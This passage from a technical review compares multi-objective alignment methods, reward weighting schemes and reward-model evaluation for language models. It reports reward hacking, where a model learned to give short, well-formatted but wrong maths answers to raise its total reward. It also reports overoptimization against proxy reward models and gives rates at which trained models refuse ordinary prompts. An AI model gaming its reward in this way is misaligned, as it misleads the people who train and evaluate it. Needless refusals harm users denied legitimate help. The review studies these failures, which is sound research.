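None of these methods shows whether separate criteria are better than an overall score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, usually with GPT-4o mini as the judge supplying the rewards. In the baseline, the judge gave each reply one rating from 1 to 10. In the rubric versions, the judge also saw criteria written for that question. One criterion, for a question about a patient with severe acidosis, required the reply to recommend about 150 milliequivalents of bicarbonate over the first four hours, although the standard formula gives 780.

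In the main medical experiment, which used about 20,000 prompts, the model trained with the best rubric version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than the model trained with a single rating. In a smaller experiment that separates the possible causes of this gain, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
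|---|---|
| Single rating | 23.9% |
| Single rating, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The difference between the first row and the fourth is 12 points, but it includes the benefit of a reference answer. The rubric adds 8.1 points when neither method has a reference answer and 4.2 when both do. These gains are still substantial and suggest that an overall rating without guidance is a weak reward.

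However, this is not evidence for keeping objectives separate, because every model in the table learned from one reward. In all the rubric rows, the judge reads the criteria and returns a single rating. Scoring each criterion separately and adding the results with fixed weights worked less well overall. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same four equally weighted criteria for every prompt (correctness, completeness, concision and practical usefulness). This version is the most like ordinary multi-objective alignment, and it did worse than criteria written for each question. In another test, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. The benefit seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer to each question contains.

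Even that benefit depends on the judge that supplies the rewards. Gunjal and colleagues found that the rubric's advantage over a single rating was 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.1 with a 14-billion one, 0.8 with a 32-billion one and 2.6 with GPT-4o mini. They describe the improvement as consistent, but it was negligible with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

GPT-4o mini also scored the test replies in the main experiment, and HealthBench consists of rubrics, so the test resembles the training. Two results make it less likely that this resemblance explains the whole improvement. Training on HealthBench's human-written rubrics gave no advantage over training on generated ones. In a separate experiment on science questions, the rubric version scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test without rubrics.

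### One reward and five qualities

The trade-offs from training on a single reward can also vary widely with the training algorithm. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., 2025) compares four algorithms, each applied to the same version of LLaMA-7B with the same mixture of instruction-following and safety data. PPO, the usual optimiser in RLHF, maximises a reward model's score. DPO learns from pairs of replies, while KTO needs only a label marking each reply as desirable or not. ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary training on good replies and has no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Janiak and colleagues presented the study at the EACL student research workshop in March 2026.

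The evaluation covered factuality, conciseness, safety, proactivity and diversity. Proactivity means that a model refusing a harmful request also offers a safer alternative or some guidance. For most of these qualities, a judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, compared each reply with a reference answer, and the reply succeeded if it was at least as good as the reference. In a check on 1,920 question–response pairs, human annotators agreed with the judge 98.4% of the time on safety and 84.8% on proactivity.

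The table gives results on prompts from outside the training sets, with responses sampled at a temperature of 1.0. The 805 ordinary prompts come from AlpacaEval and the 700 harmful ones from BeaverTails. Higher is better in the first three columns and lower in the last two.

| Training | Factuality | Conciseness | Proactivity | Harmful prompts answered | Ordinary prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
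| Starting model | 60.5% | 48.7% | 9.9% | 58.1% | 1.4% |
| PPO | 58.9% | 56.1% | 46.1% | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| DPO | 66.2% | 25.6% | 63.2% | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| ORPO | 62.1% | 44.1% | 22.7% | 41.6% | 1.7% |
| KTO | 66.9% | 31.9% | 36.8% | 28.6% | 0.9% |

No model Pareto-dominates another, although differences of two or three points in factuality could easily be due to chance. Diversity varied little. DPO gave the safest and most proactive replies but also by far the most verbose, while PPO gave the most concise. A set of models can therefore cover a wide range of trade-offs without any multi-objective method. Researchers who present such a range as an achievement should check that their Pareto front extends beyond the points that ordinary algorithms reach.

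The separate safety columns are more informative than the study's combined safety score. One third of the combined score depends on not refusing ordinary prompts, so the starting model appears moderately safe at 60.2%, even though it answers 58% of harmful prompts.

Janiak and colleagues connect DPO's proactivity with its long replies, but they measured proactivity on harmful prompts and conciseness on ordinary ones. A model could answer ordinary questions briefly and still explain its refusals. The apparent trade-off may be a pattern that the DPO model learned from this data, and a better method might remove it.

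The same reward model can raise or lower a quality depending on the algorithm used with it. Janiak and colleagues trained a model with PPO and also used the same reward model to choose the best of 16 replies from the starting model. PPO training raised conciseness from 48.7% to 56.1%, while choosing the best of 16 lowered it to 33.5%. A paper that reports a "single-reward baseline" therefore has to name the algorithm as well as the reward.

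Rankings also changed with the test set. On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, which supplied the safety training data, KTO answered 4.0% of harmful prompts and PPO 5.2%. On DataAdvisor, a set of harmful prompts not used in training, KTO answered 34.3% and PPO 2.0%.

### Equal data, tuning and compute

Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons with the starting model in this study are not quite fair. The starting model was trained only on instruction-following data, whereas the four algorithms also used safety data, so part of the improvement in safety must come from the extra data. Comparisons between the four algorithms do not have this problem. When one of the methods is multi-objective, the overall-preference model should likewise be trained on the same prompts and replies as its competitor, even if developers have to collect overall judgements for them.

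Compute is harder to equalise. Lee and colleagues report these training costs on BeaverTails for harmlessness and helpfulness.

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 8.95 |
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | At least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 20.37 |
| One run per setting of the weights | 101.94 |

Each of the two rewarded soups specialists took about 9.3 hours to train, roughly as long as MAESTRO's only model. MAESTRO therefore takes about half the total training time, and the difference should grow with the number of objectives. An overall-preference model would probably have taken about as long as one specialist, so it is hard to justify leaving it out of the comparison because of training time. The table also doesn't show which method is best for a fixed total training time. To test that, MAESTRO could have been trained for twice as long, or each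 specialist for half as long.

These hours appear to cover only the final runs, and tuning can take far longer. Lee and colleagues tried three learning rates for Panacea. For MO-ODPO, they also varied β and how the weights were sampled during training, which makes up to 18 combinations. MAESTRO used the same training settings as rewarded soups and Bone Soups. When Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with Bone Soups at three learning rates, MAESTRO had the better front each time, so its lead is unlikely to be due to a lucky setting.

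Using the same β for every method may not treat them equally, because a specialist is trained on only one objective while a steerable model's training is split among several. Lee and colleagues show that in the extreme case, where a model ignores the requested weights, each of M objectives has on average only 1/M as much influence relative to the drift penalty. Such a model would need β/M to match the specialists. The shared β may therefore have put MAESTRO at a disadvantage. Lowering it seemed to improve the fronts, although those runs also allowed more total drift.

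### Baselines that do not reproduce

Lee and colleagues could not find code for Panacea or MO-ODPO that would run in their setting, so they wrote their own, and the baseline results depend on the quality of those implementations. Their MO-ODPO model, as described earlier, barely responded to the weights, and training it for four epochs instead of one did not spread out its replies.

The way MO-ODPO learns probably explains this. It samples two replies, labels the one with the higher weighted score as preferred, and trains on the pair. If one reply is better on both objectives, it is preferred whatever the weights, and the model learns nothing about steering from the pair. The method can therefore work only if the starting model already writes pairs in which each reply is better on a different objective. Lee and colleagues leave MO-ODPO out of their main results but include Panacea, which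 they also moved to a new setting, so Panacea's scores deserve some of the same caution.

The released code for Bone Soups includes an extrapolation step and tunes its coefficients on a validation set that overlaps with the training set. Lee and colleagues left the step out because of this overlap. But they had already set aside separate validation data to tune Panacea and MO-ODPO, and could presumably have used it to tune this step too. Bone Soups tied with MAESTRO in hypervolume on summarization without the step, so the full method might have scored higher.

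Other papers disagree about which of the two methods is the stronger baseline. On Reddit summaries, *Bone Soups* reports a lower hypervolume for its own method than for Rewards-in-Context, which steered poorly and had only six points on its front. Lee and colleagues found the opposite, even without the extrapolation step. The two evaluations probably used different reference points and training settings.

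### The cheapest baseline

The baseline that takes the least compute is a model with no additional training that receives the objective weights in its prompt. Lee and colleagues found that this barely changed the replies, but their model dates from 2023. The prompt's wording also matters. When they removed the descriptions of the objectives from MAESTRO's prompt and left only the percentages, even the trained model covered less of the range at the extremes. A prompted baseline should therefore include full descriptions, and evaluators should put some effort into its wording, as they do with other methods' learning rates. They should also compare scores at the requested weights, because a method can produce a wide range of replies that are all poor.

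If prompting fails, an evaluator can still avoid training by sampling several replies and keeping the one with the highest weighted score. Janiak and colleagues tested a similar method with an old model, using an overall score to choose the best of 16 replies. On the BeaverTails prompts, selection reduced the share of harmful prompts answered from 58.1% to 45.3%, while PPO training with the same reward model reduced it to 17.9%. Training clearly improved safety more than selection did in this case. Selection works only if at least one of the 16 replies is good, and a model with no safety training may often fail to produce one.

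## Comparison with fixed-weight training

Training on separately scored objectives requires combining the scores, and the simplest way is a weighted sum with fixed weights. Comparing a new method with this baseline tests whether the new method's added complexity is worthwhile. Both methods can use the same prompts, scorers, starting model and training algorithm, so the comparison can isolate the effect of how they combine the scores.

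### Choosing the fixed weights

Equal weights are the usual choice. Their effect depends on how the developer divided up the objectives, even though they look neutral. If two of three objectives measure nearly the same quality, that quality gets two thirds of the weight.

A person or another model can set the weights instead. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, using three weightings: one with half the weight on accuracy, one with equal weights, and one favouring conciseness and clarity. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o weight the criteria separately for each training prompt. Compared with equal weights, GPT-4o's weights raised the average benchmark score by 0.6 and 0.9 points for two Qwen3 models and lowered it by 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

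For a method that produces a single compromise, the strongest baseline is the best of several fixed-weight models, each trained with a different weighting and compared on validation prompts. For a steerable model, the baseline is a separate training run for each setting of the weights, like the eleven MORLHF runs of Lee and colleagues.

### What a weighted sum can reach

Papers on adaptive weighting often reject fixed weights on mathematical grounds. Lu and colleagues argue that a fixed weighted sum provably misses any part of the Pareto front that curves inwards. In the hunting example, no weights would select the list with legal advice if it scored only 1.5 on both objectives. This seemed to illustrate their argument, but the example involved a choice among three single replies, whereas training adjusts the probability of every possible reply.

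If π(y | x) is the probability that a model gives reply y to prompt x, its average score on objective k is

J_k(π) = E_x [ Σ_y π(y | x) · r_k(x, y) ]

A policy's average score is linear in the probabilities it gives to replies. Using model π₁ with probability λ and model π₂ otherwise therefore gives average scores of λJ(π₁) + (1 − λ)J(π₂). This mixture is itself a random policy (a rule that gives each reply some probability), so the set of average scores that all such policies can reach is convex. The front of a convex set never curves inwards, and every point on it has the highest weighted sum for some choice of non-negative weights. The only difficulty is that points on a straight stretch of the front tie, so no choice of weights singles one out. A limit on drift from the starting model doesn't change the argument, because a mixture of two models within the limit is also within it.

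The objection to fixed weights therefore needs a further premise. One possibility is that a real model, which has a fixed number of parameters, may be unable to represent a mixture of two others, so its own front could curve inwards. Fixed-weight training would then tend to move the model towards one end of the front, while a rule that keeps raising the weight of the lagging objective could keep it in the middle. It is unclear how often this happens, because a language model has simple ways to mix two behaviours. If it samples its replies, it can choose between the behaviours at random through its opening words. Even if it always gives its most likely reply, it can answer half the prompts one way and half the other.

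Training can also fail to find the best policy for its reward weights. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. A correct, well-formatted reply of acceptable length scores (1, 1, 1), the best possible result under any positive weights. But the model learned to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers that score (0, 1, 1). Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Once most sampled replies are wrong, training has few correct ones to reinforce. The weighted sum was still higher for correct answers, so this was a failure of the search. Lu and colleagues describe the same kind of difficulty when they point out that a model's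 scores depend on its parameters in a highly non-convex way.

Finally, a developer may have a nonlinear aim, such as making every reply tolerable on both objectives, and so judge each reply by its lower score. The coin toss between the plain list and the refusal would then always earn 0, and the list with legal advice would earn 1.5. No weighted sum of the two averages expresses this aim, but the developer can reward the lower score directly, without adaptive weights. Huang and colleagues tested a roughly similar baseline, which concentrates on the lowest-scoring criterion, and it averaged about 3 to 4 points below equal weights on their benchmarks.

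The experiments of Lu and colleagues are not a good test of the convexity argument either, because one of their two methods never changes the balance between objectives. It multiplies the whole weighted reward by

0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV)

where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the latest version of the model adds on validation problems. Across three training algorithms and three weightings, this beat fixed weights on all three objectives in four of nine comparisons. In the other five, each method was better on something.

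One of the algorithms was GRPO, which most papers on adaptive weighting also use. It samples a group of replies to each prompt and converts each reply's reward R_i into an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that reply:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

In GRPO, multiplying every reward in the group by the same number leaves the advantages unchanged, so the multiplier used by Lu and colleagues should have had almost no effect unless they modified GRPO. If they did not, the GRPO gain they report under the accuracy-focused weights, from 83.2% to 85.0% accuracy with shorter replies, would be due to chance.

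Lu and colleagues' other method does change the objectives' weights, using the gradient of each objective. On maths with Qwen3-8B, they report a Pareto front that dominates the fronts from all three fixed weightings. This evidence is more relevant, although three weightings are a coarse sample of the possible ones.

### How adaptive methods set the weights

Yuan and colleagues propose Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which gives more weight to an objective if its scores are low, unstable or no longer improving. For each objective i, AMRP keeps a running mean μ_i, a running standard deviation σ_i and the latest change in the mean, Δ_i. With K objectives and an average μ̄ of their means, the weights are

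S_i = softplus(k_s · (μ̄ − μ_i))

V_i = 1 + λ · σ_i / (μ_i + ε)

P_i = softplus(−k_p · Δ_i)

w_i = K · S_i V_i P_i / Σ_j S_j V_j P_j

Softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z) is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. The developer chooses k_s, λ and k_p. The small number ε prevents division by zero. The weights average to one instead of summing to one, which makes no difference in GRPO.

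Suppose accuracy averages 0.25, format and length both average 0.9, and all three averages are stable. If each score is either 0 or 1, the default settings for maths give weights of about 2.67 for accuracy and 0.17 for each of the others. A correct reply that fails on format and length then earns 2.67, while a wrong reply that passes on both earns 0.33. With equal weights of 1, the correct reply would earn 1 and the wrong one 2.

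Huang and colleagues apply a similar idea to rubrics. Their method, Focal Reward, starts from fixed base weights, either equal or chosen by GPT-4o. For each prompt it estimates how well the best of the sampled replies already satisfy each criterion:

q_k = Σ_i ρ_i · s̄_ik / 10, where ρ_i = exp(R_i/T) / Σ_j exp(R_j/T)

w_k ∝ (1 − q_k + ε)^γ · w_base,k

Here s̄_ik is reply i's average score out of 10 on criterion k, R_i is its reward under the base weights, and T controls how strongly the estimate favours the best replies. With the default γ = 2, the formula multiplies a criterion's weight by about 0.20 when q = 0.55 and by about 0.04 when q = 0.80.

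In one example, the user asks the model to pretend to be a named man living in the UK. The criterion requiring a first-person reply had q = 0.55, and the other five had q between 0.80 and 0.92. Focal Reward raised the first-person criterion's share of the weight from 37.5% to 78.2%. The model trained with fixed weights wrote a third-person profile of the man, while the one trained with Focal Reward introduced itself as him.

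Other rules favour objectives that are already improving. SPARD multiplies each objective's weight by exp(ηQ_i), where Q_i is the recent rise in that objective's mean score minus a deduction for instability, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. DRBO, a 2025 method that Yuan and colleagues use as a baseline, has one version with each kind of rule.

| Method | Gives more weight to an objective whose scores are |
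|---|---|
| DRBO, inverse version | Low |
| DRBO, delta version | Improving |
| SPARD | Improving steadily |
| AMRP | Low, unstable or no longer improving |
| Focal Reward | Low among the best replies to the same prompt |

A rule that favours objectives with low scores can waste training on one that the model cannot improve, while a rule that favours objectives that are improving can shift training away from a difficult one too early.

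GDPO leaves the stated weights alone and changes the normalization. GRPO adds up the scores and then standardizes the total, but GDPO standardizes each objective within the group first:

u_i = Σ_k w_k · (r_ik − r̄_k) / d_k

where r̄_k and d_k are the group's mean and standard deviation on objective k. It then standardizes u_i over the whole batch. The effective weight is w_k/d_k, which changes from one group to the next even though w_k is fixed.

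A calculation in *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Suppose eight replies to a maths problem are all correct, but one scores 0.01 lower than the others for length. GDPO gives that reply an advantage of −2.47. If instead four replies are correct with full marks for length and four are wrong with none, each wrong reply gets only −1.87. GDPO therefore penalises a correct reply for a trivial difference in length more heavily than it penalises a wrong reply.

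### AMRP's results depend on the task

Yuan and colleagues tested AMRP on open-ended requests, answers with citations, and maths problems. For the open-ended test, they trained on HelpSteer2 prompts. The reward model ArmoRM scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence during training, and also scored the test replies. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a scale of 0 to 100. All rows except the last average the objectives equally.

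| Test | Untrained | Equal weights | DRBO, delta | DRBO, inverse | AMRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests | 57.91 | 78.92 | 78.94 | 78.74 | **79.50** |
| Answers with citations | 42.79 | 51.03 | 44.80 | 57.58 | **59.13** |
| Maths, all objectives | 45.97 | 75.35 | **80.74** | 79.15 | 66.75 |
| Maths, accuracy only | 55.92 | 37.53 | 51.15 | 43.52 | **60.72** |

On open-ended requests, training with equal weights added 21 points and AMRP added another 0.58. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMRP's advantage over equal weights was 0.54. Yuan and colleagues attribute the small gains to the high correlation among the three ArmoRM scores, which leaves little imbalance for AMRP to correct. This is plausible, since helpfulness and correctness rarely favour different replies in the original HelpSteer ratings either. The correlation also means that the choice of weights hardly matters in the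 paper's only open-ended test.

SPARD's adaptive weights have an effect of similar size on open-ended text when separated from the method's other part, which gives more weight to certain kinds of training prompt. When Zhi and colleagues switched that other part off, adaptive weights beat equal weights on five benchmarks by an average of about 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.4 for Qwen3-8B. The full method's gains on the same benchmarks were 2.0 and 1.9 points. On Creative Writing v3, adaptive weights alone added about one point for each model.

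AMRP gains much more on answers with citations, where the two objectives are correctness and citation quality. It raised the combined score for Qwen3-4B-Instruct by 8.1 points. The inverse version of DRBO, which simply favours lower-scoring objectives, achieved about four fifths of that gain. In one example of the problem with fixed weights, the retrieved passages named the person the question asked for, but the model wrote a fluent, well-cited description of a government department without naming him.

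The gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was even larger, from 59.21 to 75.56, but about three quarters of it came from correctness on ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations. That score rose from 14.83 to 65.33, while no Qwen model in the comparison scored above 25. The training reward and the test score both came from an automatic check of whether the answer supports certain claims, and the test had only 200 questions. Reading the answers would help establish whether correctness really improved fourfold.

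On maths, the best method depends on how the objectives are combined into a score. Training with equal weights beats AMRP on the average of the three objectives, by 75.35 to 66.75, but AMRP wins on accuracy, by 60.72 to 37.53. AMRP has the higher weighted score only if accuracy carries more than about 51% of the weight, and it beats the delta version of DRBO only if accuracy carries more than about 73%. Most people who ask for the answer to a maths problem would probably accept those weights, but the training baseline weights the objectives equally.

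The plain average is also misleading because format and length measure almost the same thing. Replies that reach the 3,000-token limit score zero for length, and they usually also fail on format because they have not closed the required tags. The two scores were within a point of each other for every trained Qwen model in this comparison. Equal weights therefore gave about two thirds of the reward to finishing within the token limit.

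However, equal-weight training did badly even on the equally weighted objective it optimized. The delta version of DRBO beat it on all three objectives, as did a fixed weighting that put half the weight on accuracy and raised accuracy to 45.92%. These results support Yuan and colleagues' view that the model had become stuck, but they also show that equal weights were an easy baseline to beat.

Much of AMRP's advantage disappears with a different algorithm. With GDPO, the accuracy of equal-weight training rises to 52.54%, and AMRP's lead falls from 23.2 points to 4.7. With PPO, the lead is 3.5 points. A simpler remedy might also work with GRPO. Leng and colleagues use a gate that gives wrong answers no reward for length. If Yuan and colleagues had applied the same rule to both format and length, a wrong answer that met both targets would have received no reward under fixed weights.

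### Focal Reward's 18 comparisons

Huang and colleagues tested Focal Reward on three models and six benchmarks and report that it beat the best fixed baseline in all 18 comparisons. The table gives the average score over the six benchmarks.

| Starting model | Equal weights | Focal, from equal weights | GPT-4o weights | Focal, from GPT-4o weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.49 | 45.68 | 43.25 | 45.25 |
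| Qwen3-8B | 58.01 | 60.02 | 58.64 | 59.96 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 65.47 | 67.91 | 66.36 | 68.86 |

The claim is based on whichever of the two Focal variants did better. On Arena-Hard with Qwen3-8B, the variant that started from GPT-4o's weights scored 60.47, above the best fixed baseline at 60.23. The variant that started from equal weights scored 59.83, below both that baseline and the equal weights themselves, which scored 60.12. Focal Reward wins 35 of 36 comparisons between a variant and its own starting weights.

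The 18 comparisons for each variant are not fully independent, because they rest on six pairs of trained models. For each starting model, Huang and colleagues trained one version on general prompts and tested it on four benchmarks, and trained another on science prompts and tested it on two. If Focal Reward had no effect, the chance that 18 independent comparisons would all favour it is 1 in 262,144. If luck in a training run carried over to all of its benchmarks, the chance that all six pairs would favour it is 1 in 64, which still makes the result reasonably good evidence of an effect.

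The most direct evidence that changing the weights during training matters comes from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues calculated the Focal weights at the start and then kept them fixed. On the four general benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 46.04 with these frozen weights, 46.15 with equal weights and 48.62 with the full method, so the gain evidently did not come from better starting weights. Fixed weights tuned on the results of earlier runs might still do better, because the frozen ones reflect only what was difficult for the model before training.

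The paper's mathematical argument adds less. Huang and colleagues prove that fixed weights lose more when some criteria have much more room for improvement than others. But the proof assumes that a criterion's useful training signal grows with its remaining room for improvement, which is most of what they need to show to justify the method.

### Chance in the prompts and in the training

The margin of 0.24 points on Arena-Hard is far too small to mean anything by itself. If a model wins 60% of comparisons on 500 prompts, the 95% margin of error from the choice of prompts is

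1.96 · √(0.6 · 0.4 / 500) = 0.043

or about 4.3 points in either direction. This treats every prompt as a win or a loss, so it is only approximate when the judge also records ties or degrees of preference. For the difference between two win rates measured on separate sets of 500 prompts, the margin would be about 6.1 points.

Testing both models on the same prompts narrows the margin, because some requests are hard for both models and some are easy for both. Only the prompts on which their results differ affect the comparison. Suppose one model beats the reference on 62% of prompts and the other on 58%, and their results differ on 100 of the 500. The better model must then have won 60 of those 100 and the other model 40. The standard error of the difference is

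√(100 − 20²/500) / 500 = 0.020

which gives a margin of about 3.9 points. The difference of four points is just large enough to count as more than chance, though it would have been well within the margin for separate prompts. A paper that reports only the two win rates leaves readers unable to make this calculation. Publishing the result for each prompt would solve the problem.

Some differences are large enough to detect without pairing. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two Focal variants scored 88.69 and 83.99 on Arena-Hard, compared with 80.21 for the best fixed baseline. The 4.7-point gap between the variants isn't purely chance, since they use different base weights, but it is a reason to be cautious about the size of the effect.

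Adding prompts cannot remove the variation that comes from training. Two runs with the same method and data but different random seeds sample different replies and end up as different models. If a method's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation s, and the evaluator trains m models per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is approximately

√(2s²/m + v/n)

where v is the variance of the paired difference across prompts and n is the number of prompts. With s = 1.5 points and one run each, seeds alone contribute a margin of about 4.2 points, however many prompts there are. Five runs each would reduce this to about 1.9. An estimate of s from one method may not suit another, as the uneven spread in Lee and colleagues' results showed.

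Yuan and colleagues state in an appendix that their main tables generally report single runs with fixed seeds. Huang and colleagues averaged repeated scores from the judge, which reduces variation from the judge but not from the prompts or training. They also averaged timing measurements over several training runs, but they do not describe repeating the training for the benchmark scores.

AMRP's maths tests also have fewer independent questions than they appear to. The test set for AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 960 items, but these are 30 problems that each appear 32 times. The model always chose its most likely next token, so its replies to the copies should be nearly identical. AMRP's accuracy of 32% would have a margin of error of about 3 points with 960 separate problems, but with 30 it is about 17 points.

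### Whether the fixed weights were tuned

Yuan and colleagues used different AMRP settings for maths, for each of the two citation datasets and for open-ended requests. For maths, they report twelve combinations of settings. The one in their main results has the highest average accuracy, 60.72%, and the other eleven average 57.4%. These scores come from the same test problems as the main results, so if they used these scores to choose the settings, the 60.72% is slightly too high.

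Yuan and colleagues gave fixed weights much less attention. On maths, they tried equal weights and one alternative with half the weight on accuracy. AMRP can put nearly 90% of the weight on accuracy when the model is performing poorly, as in the example above. A fixed weight of 80% or 90% on accuracy would have been an obvious comparison, and it is unclear how much of AMRP's lead would have remained.

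Researchers in multi-task learning, which trains one network to do several tasks, have had the same dispute. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, by Kurin and colleagues (2022), found that adding up the tasks' losses matched or beat more complex methods when training also used standard regularization. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, by Xin and colleagues (2022), found that specialized methods did no better than well-tuned fixed weights. Neither result settles the question for language models trained by reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training examples and can stop producing correct ones.

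The comparison by Leng and colleagues comes closest to a recent test on language models. They trained three models on a mixture of maths, code, instruction-following and writing. Every task had a main objective and a secondary reward for length, and writing also had one from a reward model. The table gives average scores on 15 benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
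| GRPO, fixed weights | 54.68 | 57.90 | 55.26 |
| GDPO, fixed weights | 54.31 | 58.35 | 53.89 |
| SAW, adaptive objective weights | 54.21 | 57.99 | 54.45 |
| MT-GRPO, adaptive task weights | 53.07 | 57.20 | 56.71 |
| CONCUR-T | 58.69 | 64.01 | 59.13 |

SAW adjusts each objective's weight according to how much its scores vary relative to their mean, and MT-GRPO gives more weight to tasks on which the model is currently weak. Neither consistently beat fixed weights. The best method in the comparison, CONCUR-T, keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the secondary scores within each group of replies. It makes the smallest changes that ensure a reply with a higher main score never has a lower secondary score, and that replies with a perfect main score all have the same secondary score. The comparison comes from the paper that proposed CONCUR, and it doesn't include AMRP or Focal Reward.

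Leng and colleagues also tested GDPO with the secondary rewards at fixed weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. Setting the weight to zero raised the maths score by more than seven points on every model and lowered the writing score by more than four. The best fixed weight therefore depends on the task, but each run used the same weight for all four tasks. A baseline with a separate weight for each task could probably have matched most of CONCUR's gain on maths, since CONCUR's maths scores are within three points of those from the zero-weight run. CONCUR's gain on writing would be harder to match, because GDPO scored lower at all three weights on every model, although the judge that gave these scores also supplied the training rewards.

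## Scoring with reward models

Many tests of multi-objective methods, like CONCUR's writing test, reuse the scorer that the method was trained with. How much this matters depends on what a reward model measures.

### From comparisons to a score

Reward-model training rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which links people's choices between replies to scores:

P(a person prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

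Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 means 88%.

The arbitrary zero point of a reward model's scores does no harm when the scores are used only to choose between replies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer off by only a constant still ranks every reply correctly.

The unit of a reward model's scores is almost as arbitrary. Each extra point multiplies the odds that a reply is preferred by about 2.7, but those odds depend on who made the comparisons. The same two replies would be 1 point apart if 73% of a mixed crowd preferred one of them, and 2.9 points apart if 95% of trained annotators did. Once a model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores fits the recorded choices even better, so the scale also depends partly on when the developer stops training.

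### What "humour" becomes in practice

Lee and colleagues score humour in MAESTRO with the logit of their humour classifier. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this logit has a meaningful zero, where the classifier gives both classes equal probability. But the classifier only has to tell two kinds of text apart, so the funnier of two humorous replies won't necessarily get the higher logit.

MAESTRO's prompt describes humour as keeping the reply brief and casual, with quick clarifying questions or light, playful asides. Only the asides have much to do with being funny. The same prompt includes thoroughness in its description of helpfulness, so the trade-off the paper plots between humour and helpfulness may largely be one between short, chatty replies and long, formal ones.

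Even within one paper, the same objective can mean different things on different datasets because different reward models score it. *MAVIS* (2025) scores helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF with models built on GPT-2 large, but on SafeRLHF it uses 7-billion-parameter models trained by another group.

### One scorer for training and testing

If a paper tests a model with the reward model used to train it, a higher score shows that the optimization worked, but not that the text improved. In the open-ended test of AMRP, the adaptive weighting method, for example, Yuan and colleagues used ArmoRM for both training and testing, with test prompts from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. The results are reported under the benchmarks' names, but they are ArmoRM scores rather than the win rates or grades that those benchmarks normally produce.

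The scores of the two starting models show how hard such results are to interpret. Training with equal weights raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only from 77.75 to 81.01, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 21 points, which shrank the gap between them from 20 points to two. Qwen's answers may have become much better. But training limited replies to 512 tokens, and if the test had the same limit, Qwen may only have learned to finish its answers within it. It may also have learned a style that ArmoRM overrates. Any of these changes could have raised the score, and AMRP's small further gain is just as ambiguous. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not validate the rewards.

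New prompts rule out some explanations. We can split a score into three parts:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(y) + e(x, y)

Here q is real quality, b is a bias that applies to every prompt, and e is an error specific to one prompt and reply. A model that memorizes high-scoring replies to the training prompts can raise its score through e, but only on those prompts. Gains from b carry over to new prompts. For example, if a scorer adds half a point for every 50 extra words, a model that learns to write 100 more words gains a full point on every prompt, including those it has never seen.

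Testing on new objectives also offers limited protection if they come from the same reward model. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains on pairs of ArmoRM's 19 outputs and tests on five, three of which were not used in training. This tests whether a model generalizes to preferences it was not trained on. But all 19 outputs come from one network, so a bias in how that network represents text can affect both the training objectives and the new ones.

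Using the same reward models for training and scoring is less of a problem when every method in the comparison was optimized for them. Xie and colleagues used open reward models to label UniARM's training pairs and apparently used the same ones to score its test replies. Two of the baselines, GenARM and PARM, are the same type of reward model as UniARM, and they fine-tuned all three from the same 7-billion-parameter model. UniARM's hypervolume of 129.16, compared with PARM's 108.95, is reasonable evidence that it follows those scorers more closely. The comparison would be unfair to a model trained on human choices or only prompted, because it would have had no chance to learn the scorers' biases.

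### Overoptimization

The bias does the most damage when training optimizes heavily for the score. In the classic experiment, from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human annotators with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, then optimized language models against the proxies. Because the gold model could score any number of replies, they could track both scores throughout. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score eventually fell. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

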